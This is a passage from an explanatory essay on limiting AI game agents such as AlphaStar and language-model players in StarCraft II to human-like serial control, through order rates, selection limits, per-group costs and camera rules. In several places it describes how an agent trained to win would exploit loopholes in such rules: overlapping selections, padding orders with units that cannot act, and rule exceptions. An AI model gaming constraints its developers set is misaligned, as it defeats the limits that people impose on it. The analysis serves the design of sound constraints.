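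This kind of breadth can matter a great deal in a full game. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) had AI coding agents write programs that play StarCraft II. One program took 46,824 of the 48,000 allowed game steps, or about 35 minutes, to win a game. The coding agent found that the army was wandering because the program had no record of where the remaining enemy buildings were. It rewrote the program to divide the map among several squads that searched at the same time, and the next attempt took 67% fewer steps. A rule of one order at a time would hardly have slowed this search, because each squad needs only an occasional order and then walks for a long time.

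The queued field extends this further by letting a unit carry out several orders one after another, as it does when a human player holds Shift. If an agent gives each of three squads a route of four points before a battle, it uses twelve orders while it has nothing urgent to do. When the battle starts, the squads keep moving along their routes, and every new order can go to the fight. In the terms used for remote-controlled robots, queuing lengthens the neglect time.

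AlphaStar could also keep track of such plans easily, since its observations included each unit's order queue and progress on the current order. A person can queue orders too, but has to remember many of them.

A queue of orders can't replace quick reactions because it holds a fixed sequence with no conditions. A squad ambushed on the way to its second point has no stored order for responding. Queued orders help with marches, construction and production, but in a close fight the right order depends on what the enemy just did.

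### Twenty units to twenty places

In a close fight, the rule matters only if the time between orders is long enough. Suppose a player wants to send 20 soldiers to 20 different places because a shell will land among them in half a second. The table compares four ways of giving the orders, counting one full interval per order.

| Way of giving the orders | Time for all 20 | Soldiers with an order after half a second |
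|---|---|---|
| One list with 20 orders | 0.045 seconds | 20 |
| One order per game step | 0.9 seconds | 11 |
| 22 orders per five seconds, evenly spaced | 4.5 seconds | 2 |
| A person at 300 APM, with three counted actions per soldier (one to select, two for an order with a target) | 12 seconds | 0 |

The second and third rows both follow the rule of one order with one target. A program that sends an order in every game step still saves more than half of the soldiers, and a human opponent would see the whole group scatter almost at once. A program that sends evenly spaced orders at the slower rate saves two soldiers, which is much closer to what a person could do.

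The interval needed depends on how fast the situation changes. For soldiers crossing the map, it makes no difference whether the last one sets out 0.9 or 4.5 seconds after the first. In a fight where every soldier needs a new order each second, a program that sends one order per step can control 22 soldiers individually, while one limited to 22 orders per five seconds can control four.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's actions are hard to compare with a person's, because a computer can carry out different actions precisely from one step to the next.

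### An order for every unit in every step

Many research environments don't limit an agent to one order with one target at a time. In Gym-μRTS, a small strategy game by Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, an agent can give every unit its own order in each frame. The researchers compared two ways of computing these orders.

*Unit Action Simulation* runs the network once for each unit. The network picks a unit and gives it an order, and the software simulates the game state with that order applied. The network then uses that state to choose the next unit and its order. *Gridnet* runs the network once and produces an order for every square of the map. On a map of four by five squares where the player has two workers and a base, Unit Action Simulation needs three runs. Gridnet produces 20 orders in one run, and the game ignores the 17 for squares without one of the player's units.

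Huang and colleagues trained agents with Gridnet and with Unit Action Simulation, and the two methods had similar win-loss results. The Gridnet agents earned more of the smaller rewards given during play. They gathered resources more effectively, using three workers instead of the usual two, and produced more barracks and soldiers. The researchers suspect this is because Gridnet credits a reward to the whole set of orders, while Unit Action Simulation credits it to a single order.

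The best agent won 91% of its games against 13 other programs. It used a type of network that had improved results with Unit Action Simulation, while Gridnet had done better with another type. Working out orders one at a time therefore does not obviously handicap an agent. This method is also faster than Gridnet when a player has few units, but slower when there are many.

Under both methods, the software collects the orders for all units and then sends them to the game together, so the comparison does not test serial control. An agent that decides on its orders one by one can still have full parallel control if the game pauses while it decides. To test serial control, the researchers would have had to let the game advance after each order.

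Newer environments for StarCraft II combat also let each soldier act separately. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent five soldiers, who can either reach a marker on the map or defeat a group of enemies. Each step, a soldier can stand still, move in one of eight directions or attack a specific enemy within range. Against eight enemies, each soldier has up to 17 choices, which makes up to about 1.4 million combinations for all five. In AlphaStar's format, giving each of the five soldiers a different order would take five actions.

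### Language models as players

Several agents from 2025 and 2026 use a language model to choose the orders. The agent in *AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) receives a picture of the battlefield and a written description. It gives each unit in turn a target to attack, a place to move to or an ability to use, then sends all the orders in one step. It makes two such decisions per second of play.

Each decision can include every unit, so the number of decisions per second can greatly understate how much an agent controls in parallel. In one of the scenarios, the agent makes two decisions per second and commands 23 units, so it can give up to 46 different orders a second. By comparison, AlphaStar's limit of 22 actions in five seconds averages 4.4 a second.

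Controlling every unit separately did not make the agent superhuman in combat. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, it won 81% of its fights between two groups of three marines. It won none in which six fast soldiers had to hit and run against eight stronger ones, and none in which two large walkers had to hold off 64 zerglings. Ma and colleagues attribute these failures to imprecise spatial judgement and inconsistency between decisions. The models are old, so the win rates are weak evidence about current ones, but they do show that an agent with separate control of every unit still has to choose good orders.

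GPT-4o also took an average of 2.3 seconds per decision, so it could decide twice per second of play only if the game waited for it. In a game that kept running, the agent would have given its units new orders less than once every two seconds.

SC2Arena, the language-model test from *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, accepts a list of orders too. Each entry has an action, one or more units and, if the action needs one, a target. One entry can send a Stalker to attack one building while the next sends a Zealot to attack another. The model decides about once every 1.5 seconds of play. Models also make many mistakes in this detailed format. Only about 48% of the small model Qwen2.5-7B's decisions were valid and executable, compared with about 89% for the larger DeepSeek-V3.

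Other agents avoid such details by giving broad commands. *Orak* (2025) tests language models on several video games and provides 72 high-level commands for StarCraft II. The model is prompted for five at a time, and the game pauses while it works. *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar list, which includes "multi-attack" and "multi-retreat". According to *SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, ready-made scripts in TextStarCraft II, an earlier environment, turn the model's broad decisions into detailed actions.

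If a script sits between the model and the game, the rule has to cover the orders that reach the game to enforce serial control. If it covers only the model's output, the model can issue a single "retreat" and the script can send thirty soldiers to thirty places.

### Why the rule needs a minimum time between orders

A minimum time still matters for slow language models. A model that takes two seconds to answer can't send an order every 45 milliseconds itself, but current models can write a fast program in advance. The programs in Huang and Xiao's experiment use StarCraft II's raw interface and don't call a language model during the game. GPT-6 Astra wrote one in each of three sessions, and these won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the game's strongest built-in opponent, which cheats. The programs that Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5 wrote for this opponent won none. These results, all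 from games against software, don't show whether the programs would beat a professional or how much parallel control contributed to their wins.

Serial control requires both a single order in each message and enough time between messages. A program that can send only one order per message, but a message in every game step, can still give about 1,300 different orders a minute. That is fewer than the tens of thousands that some older bots managed, but far more than any human player can give. If a message can hold many orders, a program limited to a few messages a second can still put an order for every unit into each one.

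A reaction delay doesn't provide this time. In live games, AlphaStar's actions took effect about 110 milliseconds after the observation they were based on. If a program can prepare its next order while the last one is delayed, such a delay makes every order equally late, so 20 orders still arrive within 0.9 seconds.

Developers also can't leave the timing to the agent's own delay field, because training rewards short delays whenever they win fights. DeepMind put a monitoring layer between AlphaStar and the game to limit the rate of actions. That layer counted actions over five seconds but did not require a fixed gap between them, so an agent that had not used its allowance could still send 20 soldiers to 20 places in less than a second.

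## Limiting which units can be selected together

Even if every order can have only one target, a single order can still go to one soldier or a whole army. Many strategy games cap the number of units a human player can select. Using a similar cap to restrict a program removes one of the disadvantages of splitting an army, and a program can get around a minimum selection size.

### From four units to no practical limit

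In *Dune II* (1992), an early real-time strategy game, players could select only one unit at a time. Patrick Wyatt, who led the programming of Blizzard's *Warcraft* (1994), disliked the frantic clicking this required to make several units fight together. He had used drawing programs in which people select objects by dragging a rectangle around them, so he built the same feature into *Warcraft*. He recalls in Code of Honor's *The making of Warcraft part 1* that his first version had no limit on how many units could be selected, and that he spent hours sending large groups around the map instead of writing more code.

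After many arguments, the *Warcraft* team settled on a limit of four units. Wyatt explains that the team wanted players to think about where they placed their soldiers, instead of "simply gathering a mob" and sending it into battle. In an interview for GamesRadar's *The making of Warcraft*, he named the company's co-founder Allen Adham as the limit's main supporter. Wyatt thought the limit was right at the time, but later conceded that four was perhaps too low. *Warcraft II* raised it to nine and *StarCraft* to twelve, and *StarCraft II* has no practical limit.

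Many players believed that the limit existed because computers of the 1990s couldn't handle larger selections. When trifecta shared Wyatt's account on a StarCraft forum (*Patrick Wyatt on the early days of Blizzard*, 2012), several players replied that it proved the limit was a deliberate design choice. For Warcraft, the evidence mostly supports those replies. Wyatt already had a working version without a limit, and the rival game *Command & Conquer* (1995) never had one. But large selections did cause technical problems. When Wyatt ordered fifty units across the map, they got stuck in a traffic jam, and GamesRadar credits the limit and changes to his code with solving this. Wyatt's account also doesn't explain why StarCraft's designers chose a limit of twelve units four years later.

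Blizzard hesitated before dropping the twelve-unit selection limit. In a Q&A before StarCraft II's release, reprinted in GosuGamers' *StarCraft 2 Q&A Batches #1-5*, the developers said that selection was unlimited for the moment but that testing might change this. *Brood War designer Rob Pardo speaks at UCI*, an attendee's notes on a 2011 talk by Blizzard's design chief, reports that the team argued about the limit for roughly a year. They recognised that it had created a skill of its own, but test players found it frustrating to drag a box around their whole army and get only twelve units.

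That skill consisted largely of giving the same order several times. To attack with 48 soldiers in StarCraft, a player would save them in four control groups, then press a number, press the attack key and click on the target for each group. That takes twelve inputs, compared with three in StarCraft II. Players who defend the limit think the extra work of controlling a large army forces a real choice, because someone busy moving 48 soldiers isn't building new ones. Others consider it an arbitrary chore. The extra work also depends on the number of units and not on their strength, so twelve giant battlecruisers need only one order, just like twelve zerglings.

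### A maximum of twelve units per order

Under this limit, keeping a large army together takes more orders, but splitting it into small groups takes no more than before. The table shows how many orders it takes to move 48 soldiers in different ways. These figures, like those in the examples below, are calculated rather than measured in games.

| Movement | No maximum | Maximum of 12 | Maximum of 4 | Maximum of 1 |
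|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 48 to one place | 1 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Four groups of 12 to four places | 4 | 4 | 12 | 48 |
| Eight groups of 6 to eight places | 8 | 8 | 16 | 48 |
| Each soldier to a different place | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 |

If a game limits how many units a player can select together, each group needs as many orders as its size divided by that maximum, rounded up. Without a maximum, sending 48 soldiers to four places in groups of twelve takes four orders. Moving them all together takes one, which leaves the player three orders to use elsewhere. With a maximum of twelve, both movements take four orders. With a maximum of one, as in Dune II, sending all 48 soldiers to one place takes 48 orders, as many as sending each to a different place.

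A maximum therefore gives an agent trained to win one less reason to keep its army together. Some players want this effect. A commenter replying to *Brood War designer Rob Pardo speaks at UCI* calls a lower selection limit the simplest way to break up the dense clumps that armies form in StarCraft II. A lower limit may make games between people more interesting, but it doesn't help enforce serial control, because it encourages an agent to fight in several places.

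A maximum does slow down orders to the whole army. Concentrating the fire of 48 soldiers on one enemy takes one order under the one-target rule alone, but four with a maximum of twelve as well. The delay is much shorter for a fast program than for a person. A program that gives one order per game step needs about 0.2 seconds for all four. A person who has already saved the four groups needs twelve actions, which take 2.4 seconds at 300 APM. A person who hasn't saved them must first divide the crowd with the mouse, and players complain that they can't predict which twelve soldiers StarCraft will pick when they draw a box around more. A program that selects units by identifier can divide the army into four groups of exactly twelve.

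AlphaStar's limit of 64 units per action works the same way, because the agent needs two orders to move a hundred zerglings and can use them to send fifty to each of two fronts.

### A minimum of twelve units per order

If a maximum selection size makes splitting an army relatively easy, a minimum might seem to make it harder. For example, if every order had to include at least twelve units, an army of 48 would appear to have at most four independent groups.

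But a program can select the same soldiers more than once. It numbers them from 1 to 48 and sends soldiers 1–12 to one place. It then sends soldiers 2–13 to a second place, leaving soldier 1 on the way to the first. Each later order drops the lowest-numbered soldier from the selection, adds the next one, and sends the twelve to a new place. After the 37th order, which moves soldiers 37–48, 36 soldiers are each heading somewhere alone and the other twelve are travelling together, which makes 37 separate groups.

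Creating these 37 groups would take 37 orders even without the minimum, so the minimum doesn't increase the number of orders. It only prevents the program from separating the last twelve soldiers. For an army of N soldiers and a minimum of m, the same method produces N − m + 1 groups with N − m + 1 orders.

The trick does disturb some soldiers along the way. In the opening scene, the program wants to pull twelve hurt soldiers back to twelve different points while eighteen healthy ones keep fighting. With the hurt soldiers numbered 1–12 and the healthy ones 13–30, the program can use these orders:

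- Order 1 sends soldiers 1–12 to the first retreat point.
- Order 2 sends soldiers 2–13 to the second, and so on until order 12 sends soldiers 12–23 to the twelfth.
- Order 13 sends all eighteen healthy soldiers back into the fight.

This takes thirteen orders, only one more than without a minimum. Eleven of the healthy soldiers stop fighting for a while, and soldier 13 is away the longest, from order 2 to order 13. If the program gives an order in every game step, that soldier is gone for half a second. At 22 evenly spaced orders per five seconds, it's gone for two and a half seconds, which could matter in a close fight. A minimum therefore has some effect when the program has to wait between orders, but hardly any when it doesn't.

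A program might also pad its selections with units that can't carry out the order, such as buildings when the order is to walk. StarCraft II's "smart casting" would be another loophole. GosuGamers reports that when a player selects several spellcasters and orders a spell, only one of them casts it. A program could meet the minimum by selecting twelve spellcasters, even though only one would act.

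A minimum would be effective only if the rule also kept group membership fixed for some time. For example, soldiers who receive an order together might have to stay together for ten seconds, with any new order to one of them going to the entire group. The second order in the sequence above would then be illegal, because soldiers 2–12 would still be tied to soldier 1. An army of 48 could have no more than four groups at a time, although the program could still choose carefully which soldiers to put together.

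Such a rule would have awkward consequences. If five soldiers in a group of twelve die, the rule must either let the remaining seven continue as a group or merge them with others. Players also need to send single workers to construct buildings or look for the enemy's base. If the rule makes an exception for workers, an agent may use them for other jobs that need individual control, such as blocking a narrow passage.

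The rule would also restrict agents more than human players are restricted. Good players often click on one badly damaged soldier and pull it out of a fight. A fixed minimum number of units per selection would prohibit this, so an agent that lost under the rule might have lost because it had less control than its opponent.

### Rectangles, control groups and free choice

A limit on the number of units also does not restrict which units a player can combine. When a human player drags a selection box, it includes every soldier inside it, wanted or not. A program with free selection can choose any set of soldiers, regardless of their positions.

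The difference matters when infantry face banelings, StarCraft II units that roll up to their enemies and explode, damaging everyone nearby. The infantry's best defence is to spread out before the banelings arrive. A human player usually does this by dragging a box around one part of the crowd, sending those units away, and then doing the same with another part.

Suppose sixteen soldiers stand in a square of four rows and four columns, and an explosion hits one soldier and the neighbours directly in front, behind and to either side. An explosion in the middle of the square hits five. A person can drag a box around the two right-hand columns and send those eight soldiers away with one order. The eight left are as tightly packed as before, so an explosion among them can still hit four.

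A program with free selection can instead pick every other soldier, like the black squares on a chessboard, and send those eight away. Each soldier who stays now has empty spaces on all four sides, so an explosion hits only one. Like the person, the program has used one order with one target. The eight who leave may still bunch up as they run, but they are moving away from the danger.

A person can also create the chessboard pattern, but it takes much longer. Any selection box that contains two of the eight soldiers also contains a soldier who should stay, so the player has to select the eight one by one, holding Shift to add each to the selection, before giving the order. The eight selections and the order, which counts as two actions, add up to ten actions, or two seconds at 300 APM.

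Control groups help with this problem only if the player sets them up in advance. A saved group can include soldiers from anywhere on the map, but the player can't know beforehand which eight will be in the right places when the banelings arrive, or which will be badly hurt a minute into the fight. There are also only ten number keys, and players in the telemetry studies used four or five groups in a game. Control groups therefore suit lasting divisions, such as keeping spellcasters separate from foot soldiers.

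The October 2019 version of AlphaStar could select sets of units anywhere. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that people can also do this with control groups, but less flexibly. They add that AlphaStar didn't seem to exploit this advantage in practice, which they attribute to what it had learned from human games.

Developers who don't want to rely on such restraint can require an agent to select units with rectangles. The agent then needs one selection for each rectangle it takes to cover a scattered group without including other units. For the chessboard, it needs eight selections and one order instead of one action.

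This slows the program down only if each selection takes time or counts towards a limit on its actions. A program that can draw one box per game step completes the eight selections and the order in about 0.4 seconds. It also never draws a box slightly too large.

### Paying for each separate group

Rectangular selection makes scattered units harder to select together. Some tabletop wargames go further and require players to spend points on every separate group they move. One is *De Bellis Antiquitatis* (DBA), a ruleset for ancient and medieval battles first published in 1990. Each player commands an army of twelve *elements*, small bases with a few model soldiers on them, and rolls a six-sided die at the start of each turn. The result is the player's number of command points, called *player initiative points*, for that turn.

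In a forum thread started by brennus (2018), experienced players explain that one point usually moves either a single element or an entire group. The elements in a group must touch and face the same way, and all must move forward the same distance or turn through the same angle. Moving a line of twelve elements as a group therefore takes one point, while moving them separately would take twelve, which is twice the highest possible roll. One player gives the example of three bands of warriors side by side in a wood. They must move individually on the rough ground, which takes three points, but once they are all completely clear of the trees, they can move as a group for one.

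Barker and Bodley Scott (2019) write in *DBM 3.2*, the rules of a larger sister game, that their command system produces visible battle lines instead of the "firework display" of independent units found in other games. They add that time, terrain and fighting gradually break up an army's organisation, and that players must devote attention to repairing it. In DBA, a broken line also takes more points to command, because each piece needs its own point. The designers' account is their impression of how people play, though, and an agent trained to win might respond differently.

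In StarCraft, the charge would close the loophole left by free selection. If soldiers had to stand next to each other to count as one group, sending away the two right-hand columns of the square would use one point, while sending away the chessboard set would use eight. Selecting the same soldiers repeatedly would not save points either, since each of the 37 orders would use at least one.

In DBA, elements normally move only when the player spends points on them, so a divided army uses more points every turn. StarCraft units, however, keep carrying out their orders. Under a direct copy of the rule, an agent could spend points once to send five squads in five directions, then let them march for thirty seconds without spending more. To discourage this, the game would have to charge points repeatedly. At one point per separate group every five seconds, five squads would use 30 points over those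 thirty seconds, compared with 6 for the same soldiers marching together.

Under a repeated charge, an optimised agent would probably keep its army together most of the time and split it when the benefit was greatest. Suppose dividing the army into four groups uses three extra points, each of which could save two soldiers if used elsewhere. Splitting is then worthwhile only if it saves more than six soldiers. On a quiet march it saves none, but just before the banelings arrive it might save fifteen. The charge would reduce the number of separate groups over the whole game but would not prevent the agent from creating many groups in the few seconds that decide a battle.

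The budget's size and timing determine how much the agent can do in those seconds. In DBA, unused points don't carry over to later turns, so players can't save up for one elaborate manoeuvre. The die also makes long plans risky. A player needs at least a 4 to move four separate groups, which happens half the time, and only one time in eight for three turns in a row. An agent under such a rule would have reason to prefer positions that hold up even after a bad roll.

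An agent would also look for exceptions. stevie (2019), in *First move uses PIPs*, quotes a DBA rule that makes an element or column's first move of a turn free if it stays on a road and meets certain other conditions. If a StarCraft version made movement along certain paths free, an agent would learn to send its separate squads that way. If it exempted workers on their automatic trips between resources and base, an agent might use those trips to position workers for a fight.

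Developers could instead subtract the charge from the agent's reward during training, without imposing a budget in the match. The agent could then keep adding groups whenever the gain outweighed the charge. Vinyals and colleagues gave AlphaStar a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so raising the chance of winning by one percentage point and lowering the chance of losing by the same amount would add 0.02 to the expected reward. If each extra group reduced the reward by 0.001, the agent could create up to twenty extra groups for that gain without lowering its expected reward. A much higher charge would discourage this, but it might also teach the agent to keep its army together when any good human player would split it.

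## Restricting orders to one place on the map

A person who fights in one corner of the map and defends a base in another has to move the camera between them. Some developers give agents a camera to impose the same limit. Under a *camera rule*, an agent can get certain information or give certain orders only within the camera's view, so it has to choose where to look. Vinyals and colleagues call this an "economy of attention", because while the agent attends to one front it can't fully see or control the others.

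The camera is separate from the *fog of war*, which hides enemies that none of a player's own units can see. When a scout reaches the edge of an enemy base, it lifts the fog there, but a person still has to move the camera to the scout to see which buildings the enemy is making. The December 2018 version of AlphaStar had no camera, so the details of those buildings appeared immediately in its list of units.

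AlphaStar's later camera showed a rectangle of 32 by 20 game units. On a map with a playable area of 150 by 150 units, the rectangle would cover about 3% of that area.

### AlphaStar's two camera rules

DeepMind gave AlphaStar a camera twice, with different rules. The January 2019 prototype could perceive only what was on its screen and, according to DeepMind's announcement that month, could direct actions only at locations in view. To send workers to a safe spot at its home base, it first had to move the camera there.

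The October 2019 version could do much more outside the view, as the table shows.

| What the agent wants to do | Does it need the view there? |
|---|---|
| Check the health of its own soldiers | No |
| Find the position of a visible enemy | No |
| Learn an enemy's type and health | Yes |
| Send soldiers to a point | No |
| Attack one particular enemy | Yes |
| Place a building | Yes |

For an enemy outside the view, the agent received only its owner, its position and a label for how the game displays it. Cloaked enemies were missing from the list unless they were in view. But the agent received full details of its own units everywhere and a coarse map that marked where they were under attack.

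These rules affect some kinds of combat more than others. The agent had to look at the fight to concentrate fire on a weak enemy, because the target was a particular unit. It could pull back a hurt soldier without looking, because it needed only the soldier's health and a point to retreat to, both of which it already had. It could also order soldiers to attack towards a point, which makes them march there and fight whatever they meet.

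In the opening scene, the camera is on the main fight when enemies land at the home base. The October version could give all 15 orders of the full response without moving the camera, as long as it sent the guards to attack towards a point. The prototype would have needed one camera move to reach the base and another to return to the fight, making 17 actions in total.

The October version couldn't tell whether small enemies outside the camera view were banelings or zerglings unless it moved the camera or remembered them from earlier. This was a disadvantage when they attacked a group of its soldiers, who should spread out against banelings but are usually better off standing close together against zerglings.

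AlphaStar chose its target points from a single grid covering the whole map. This made it less accurate than a person inside the camera view, but more accurate outside it, where a person has to click on the minimap. The agent didn't seem to exploit this extra accuracy, or its ability to select units freely.

TLO thought the October camera rule made a difference. He said that when he attacked in several places, the agent "doesn't always catch everything at the same time". This is consistent with the rule hiding some information from the agent, but TLO was one of the paper's authors, and his comment was an impression rather than a count of missed attacks.

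### How much strength the camera cost

For the January announcement, DeepMind trained two new agents, one with the raw interface and one with the prototype camera. Both started by imitating human games and then trained for a week against AlphaStar's existing league of agents. DeepMind compared them by *Match Making Rating* (MMR), Blizzard's measure of playing strength. The camera agent caught up quickly during training and ended almost level with the raw agent, at over 7,000 MMR on DeepMind's internal scale. On DeepMind's chart, both rated well above TLO and MaNa.

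The difference may be small partly because the agents without a camera already switched context only about 30 times a minute. If each switch had required a camera move, an agent would have used 30 of its roughly 280 actions per minute, or about 11%, to move the camera. This estimate is rough because DeepMind used the term "switched context" loosely.

Vinyals and colleagues later published a separate comparison using agents that had only learned to imitate people. Against Elite, one of the game's built-in opponents, the agent without a camera won 96% of its games and the agent with one won 87%. Extra training on 16,000 games won by very strong players made a difference of the same size, raising the imitation agent's win rate against Elite from 87% to 96%.

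The nine-point drop doesn't isolate the effect of breadth. An agent with a camera also has less information about its enemies, uses some of its actions to move the camera, and has to learn when people move their view, any of which could lose it games. A built-in opponent also probably strains an agent's attention less than a professional who attacks two bases at once.

The results are compatible if further training teaches an agent to use its camera well. The camera clearly hurts performance right after imitation, but the gap is small after a week of reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by playing for wins. However, the ratings come from the January prototype and the win rates come from the later, looser camera rule, so they don't track a single agent's progress.

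### MaNa's win over the prototype

MaNa played the camera prototype live on 24 January 2019, in the broadcast that revealed AlphaStar's ten earlier wins, and this time he won. He used *harassment*, small raids that do damage or draw the opponent's army out of position, and exploited AlphaStar's poor management of its units.

Korzekwa noticed that this agent seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map, and less likely to split its forces, than the agents that had beaten MaNa in December. The camera could be the reason, since the agent had to use actions to move its view and remember what was happening elsewhere instead of seeing it all the time.

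The prototype's rule may also have made splitting an army harder than gathering it. DeepMind described a limit on where the agent could aim an action, but none on which units it could order. If the agent could select soldiers outside the camera view, it could call them towards the area in view with a single order, but it had to move the camera before sending them anywhere else.

But the prototype had also trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa. Korzekwa points out that the agents that played TLO had trained for about as long as the prototype and lost 94% of their training games against the agents that beat MaNa. An undertrained agent might keep its army together because it hasn't learned to coordinate separate groups.

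A third possibility is that every version had the same weakness and MaNa needed six games to find it. Korzekwa doesn't rule this out, but he suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most. Agents that players later identified as AlphaStar on the public ladder made similar mistakes, such as crowding units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one well-placed enemy. Those agents also had a camera, so their mistakes don't show whether versions without one had the same weakness.

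A single game is also weak evidence of relative strength. Vinyals and colleagues used a rating model in which a player's chance of winning depends on the rating difference divided by 568. Under that model, an agent rated 500 points above its opponent should still lose about 19% of games.

DeepMind had a raw agent and a camera agent with the same training, so it could have separated the effect of the camera from that of training time. Counting how often each agent split its army against the same opponents would show whether the camera discouraged splitting, but the announcement gives only the agents' ratings.

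### Visiting three fronts in five seconds

The October version could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, and moving the camera was an action. If each move counts as one of the 22, an agent that visits three fronts in five seconds can give at most 19 orders. The table shows how this limit falls as the agent visits more fronts.

| Fronts visited in five seconds | Camera moves | Orders left | Orders per front, rounded down |
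|---|---|---|---|
| 1, already in view | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 19 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 17 | 3 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 |

A professional who spends two and a half seconds on each visit reaches two fronts in five seconds and performs roughly eight or nine actions there, some of which only select units. The agent can give about twice that many orders at three fronts, and each order can include any set of units.

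The camera rule also doesn't make an agent pause to take in a new scene. People lose time whenever they switch tasks, and they have to look over the new scene before acting. AlphaStar could ask for a new observation one game step after moving the camera. Even with its processing delay of 110 milliseconds, it could give its first order on the new front in less than a fifth of a second. With its average wait of 370 milliseconds, the delay would be about half a second, which is closer to human behaviour, but the camera rule did not require it to wait that long.

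Each view of the screen also gave AlphaStar more information than it gives a person. Vinyals and colleagues note that the agent received details that people have to infer or remember, such as an enemy's armour upgrades and the time until a unit can fire again. The agent also received a list of the units in view, including those hidden behind others, whereas a person looking at a crowded fight sees overlapping figures and health bars.

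Developers could add a pause after each camera move. If an agent has to wait half a second before giving its first order on a new front, three visits use up 1.5 of the five seconds. An agent that may send its actions in a quick burst can still fit all 19 orders into the remaining 3.5 seconds, so the pause doesn't reduce the total. Only 15 fit if the orders on each front must be evenly spaced at the average rate of 22 per five seconds. A pause therefore works best together with a minimum time between orders.

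None of this applies to orders that the agent can give without looking. Under the October rule, an agent could send 22 squads to 22 different points in five seconds without moving its camera. Requiring every target to be in view, as in the January prototype, would prevent this, but it would also forbid sending troops across the map by clicking on the minimap, which human players can do. A closer imitation of human play would allow such orders but make them as imprecise as a person's minimap clicks.

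### A pointer that takes time to move

A stricter approach gives the agent a virtual mouse. The agent has to move a pointer to each soldier and each target, and the software makes every movement take about as long as it would take a person.

*Fitts's law*, named after the psychologist Paul Fitts, who published it in 1954, predicts that time. In a common modern form it is

time = a + b × log₂(distance / width + 1)

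The distance is how far the pointer must travel, and the width is the size of the target. The constants a and b depend on the person and the device, and researchers estimate them by measuring real movements. The base-2 logarithm is the number of times 1 must double to reach the value in brackets.

Suppose a and b are both 100 milliseconds and a soldier is 20 pixels wide. If the pointer is 60 pixels away, the value in brackets is 60 / 20 + 1 = 4, which is two doublings, so the movement takes 100 + 2 × 100 = 300 milliseconds. If the pointer is 620 pixels away, the value is 32, or five doublings, and the movement takes 600 milliseconds. Smaller targets take longer to hit because the hand has to slow down and correct its aim.

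Pulling back the twelve hurt soldiers separately means moving the pointer to a soldier, then to a retreat point, then to the next soldier, and so on. If each movement covers 140 pixels and ends on a target 20 pixels wide, it takes 400 milliseconds. Each soldier needs two movements, so the whole retreat takes 9.6 seconds. The October version of AlphaStar needed twelve actions for the same retreat and could send them all within a second under its cap.

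A single pointer forces the agent to act in sequence because the pointer can be in only one place at a time. The time between two clicks in different places is at least the time the pointer takes to travel between them. The agent also can't save up clicks during a quiet period and use them in one burst, as it can under a cap that counts actions over several seconds.

Switching fronts also takes time. Suppose the minimap is 1,260 pixels from the fighting and the agent has to hit a spot 20 pixels wide on it. Moving the cursor there takes 700 milliseconds, and moving it back to the first soldier on the new front takes another 700. Visiting three fronts would use 4.2 of the five seconds and leave hardly any time for orders. *StarCraft II* also lets players save camera positions and jump to them with a key, so switching would be faster in practice, but only to places the agent had saved.

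The virtual mouse should also miss sometimes, because Fitts's law describes a trade-off between speed and accuracy. Researchers commonly define a target's effective width so that about 4% of clicks land outside it. At that rate, a player who clicks on twelve soldiers has a 61% chance of hitting all twelve. An agent that never missed would still be more accurate than a human player, even if its pointer moved at human speed.

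An agent can still recall a control group or start producing soldiers without moving the pointer, so developers also need to limit how fast it presses keys. To choose realistic values for a and b, they would have to record players' hands or pointers separately, because replays include commands and camera movements but not the path of the mouse. If these values were too low, the agent would still be faster than any person.

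### Agents that play from the screen

Agents that work from the screen, such as SIMA 2, are already limited to the camera view. If such an agent played *StarCraft II*, it would see everything outside that view only as dots on the minimap. It would have to read its units' health from small bars and select scattered units by clicking on them or drawing boxes around them.

A program can usually place the pointer at any coordinates it chooses, whereas a human has to move it across the screen. Current agents are slow mostly because large models take time to respond. GameWorld allows one keyboard or mouse action per response, so the response time is the minimum gap between clicks. If a model takes two seconds to respond, the agent can click 30 times a minute. If a later model responds 20 times a second, the same rule allows 1,200 clicks a minute, each in a different place.

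When an interface accepts several actions in one response, as LOLPlay does, a model's slow response time does less to enforce serial control. A slow model could plan ten clicks in one response, and the software could carry them out within a fraction of a second. The clicks would still go through one view, but they could send ten soldiers in ten directions before an opponent could react. Developers who want serial control from a screen-based agent therefore need to add delays between clicks.

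### A camera locked to the army

In early experiments for the *Two-Bridge* benchmark, Panda and colleagues locked the camera to the agent's five soldiers so that the agent could concentrate on what to do without having to learn where to look. With a free camera, soldiers could walk out of view unless the agent learned to follow them.

The agent generally selected all five soldiers and moved or attacked with them as one group. But after it defeated the enemies on the screen, it often ignored enemies outside the view and did nothing until time ran out. This happened even though the benchmark has no fog of war and the agent received a minimap.

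The lock may discourage an agent from splitting its forces, because Panda and colleagues centred the view on the group's average position. If three soldiers stand at position 10 along a road and two at position 60, their average position is 30. A view 32 units wide, like AlphaStar's, would stretch from 14 to 46 and show none of them. With a free camera, the agent could look at one group and then the other.

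The experiment can't show how strong this effect is. When Panda and colleagues locked the camera, they also changed the rules for which actions were available, so the lock may not explain the group movements. They later found that the list of available attacks had revealed where enemies were, and they judged the results unreliable. The interface they recommend has no camera and gives the agent a small overview map and the health of every soldier. It leaves out the soldiers' exact coordinates so that the agent has to navigate by the map.

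### The proposed Grok match

A match proposed for 2026 would have used a physical version of the camera rule. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok, the model made by his company xAI, would try to beat the best human team at *League of Legends*, a game between two teams of five in which each player controls one main character. *LoL* (Jack J, 2025), an analysis for the website Sheep Esports, lists the two limits Musk set. Grok would watch the monitor through a camera and see no more than a person with 20/20 vision, and it would react and click no faster than a human.

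IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* identifies the model as Grok 5 and the opponent as T1, the reigning world champions. T1 replied on social media that it was ready. Its best-known player, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December 2025 that he believed people could win the match. By April 2026, the organisers hadn't confirmed a date.

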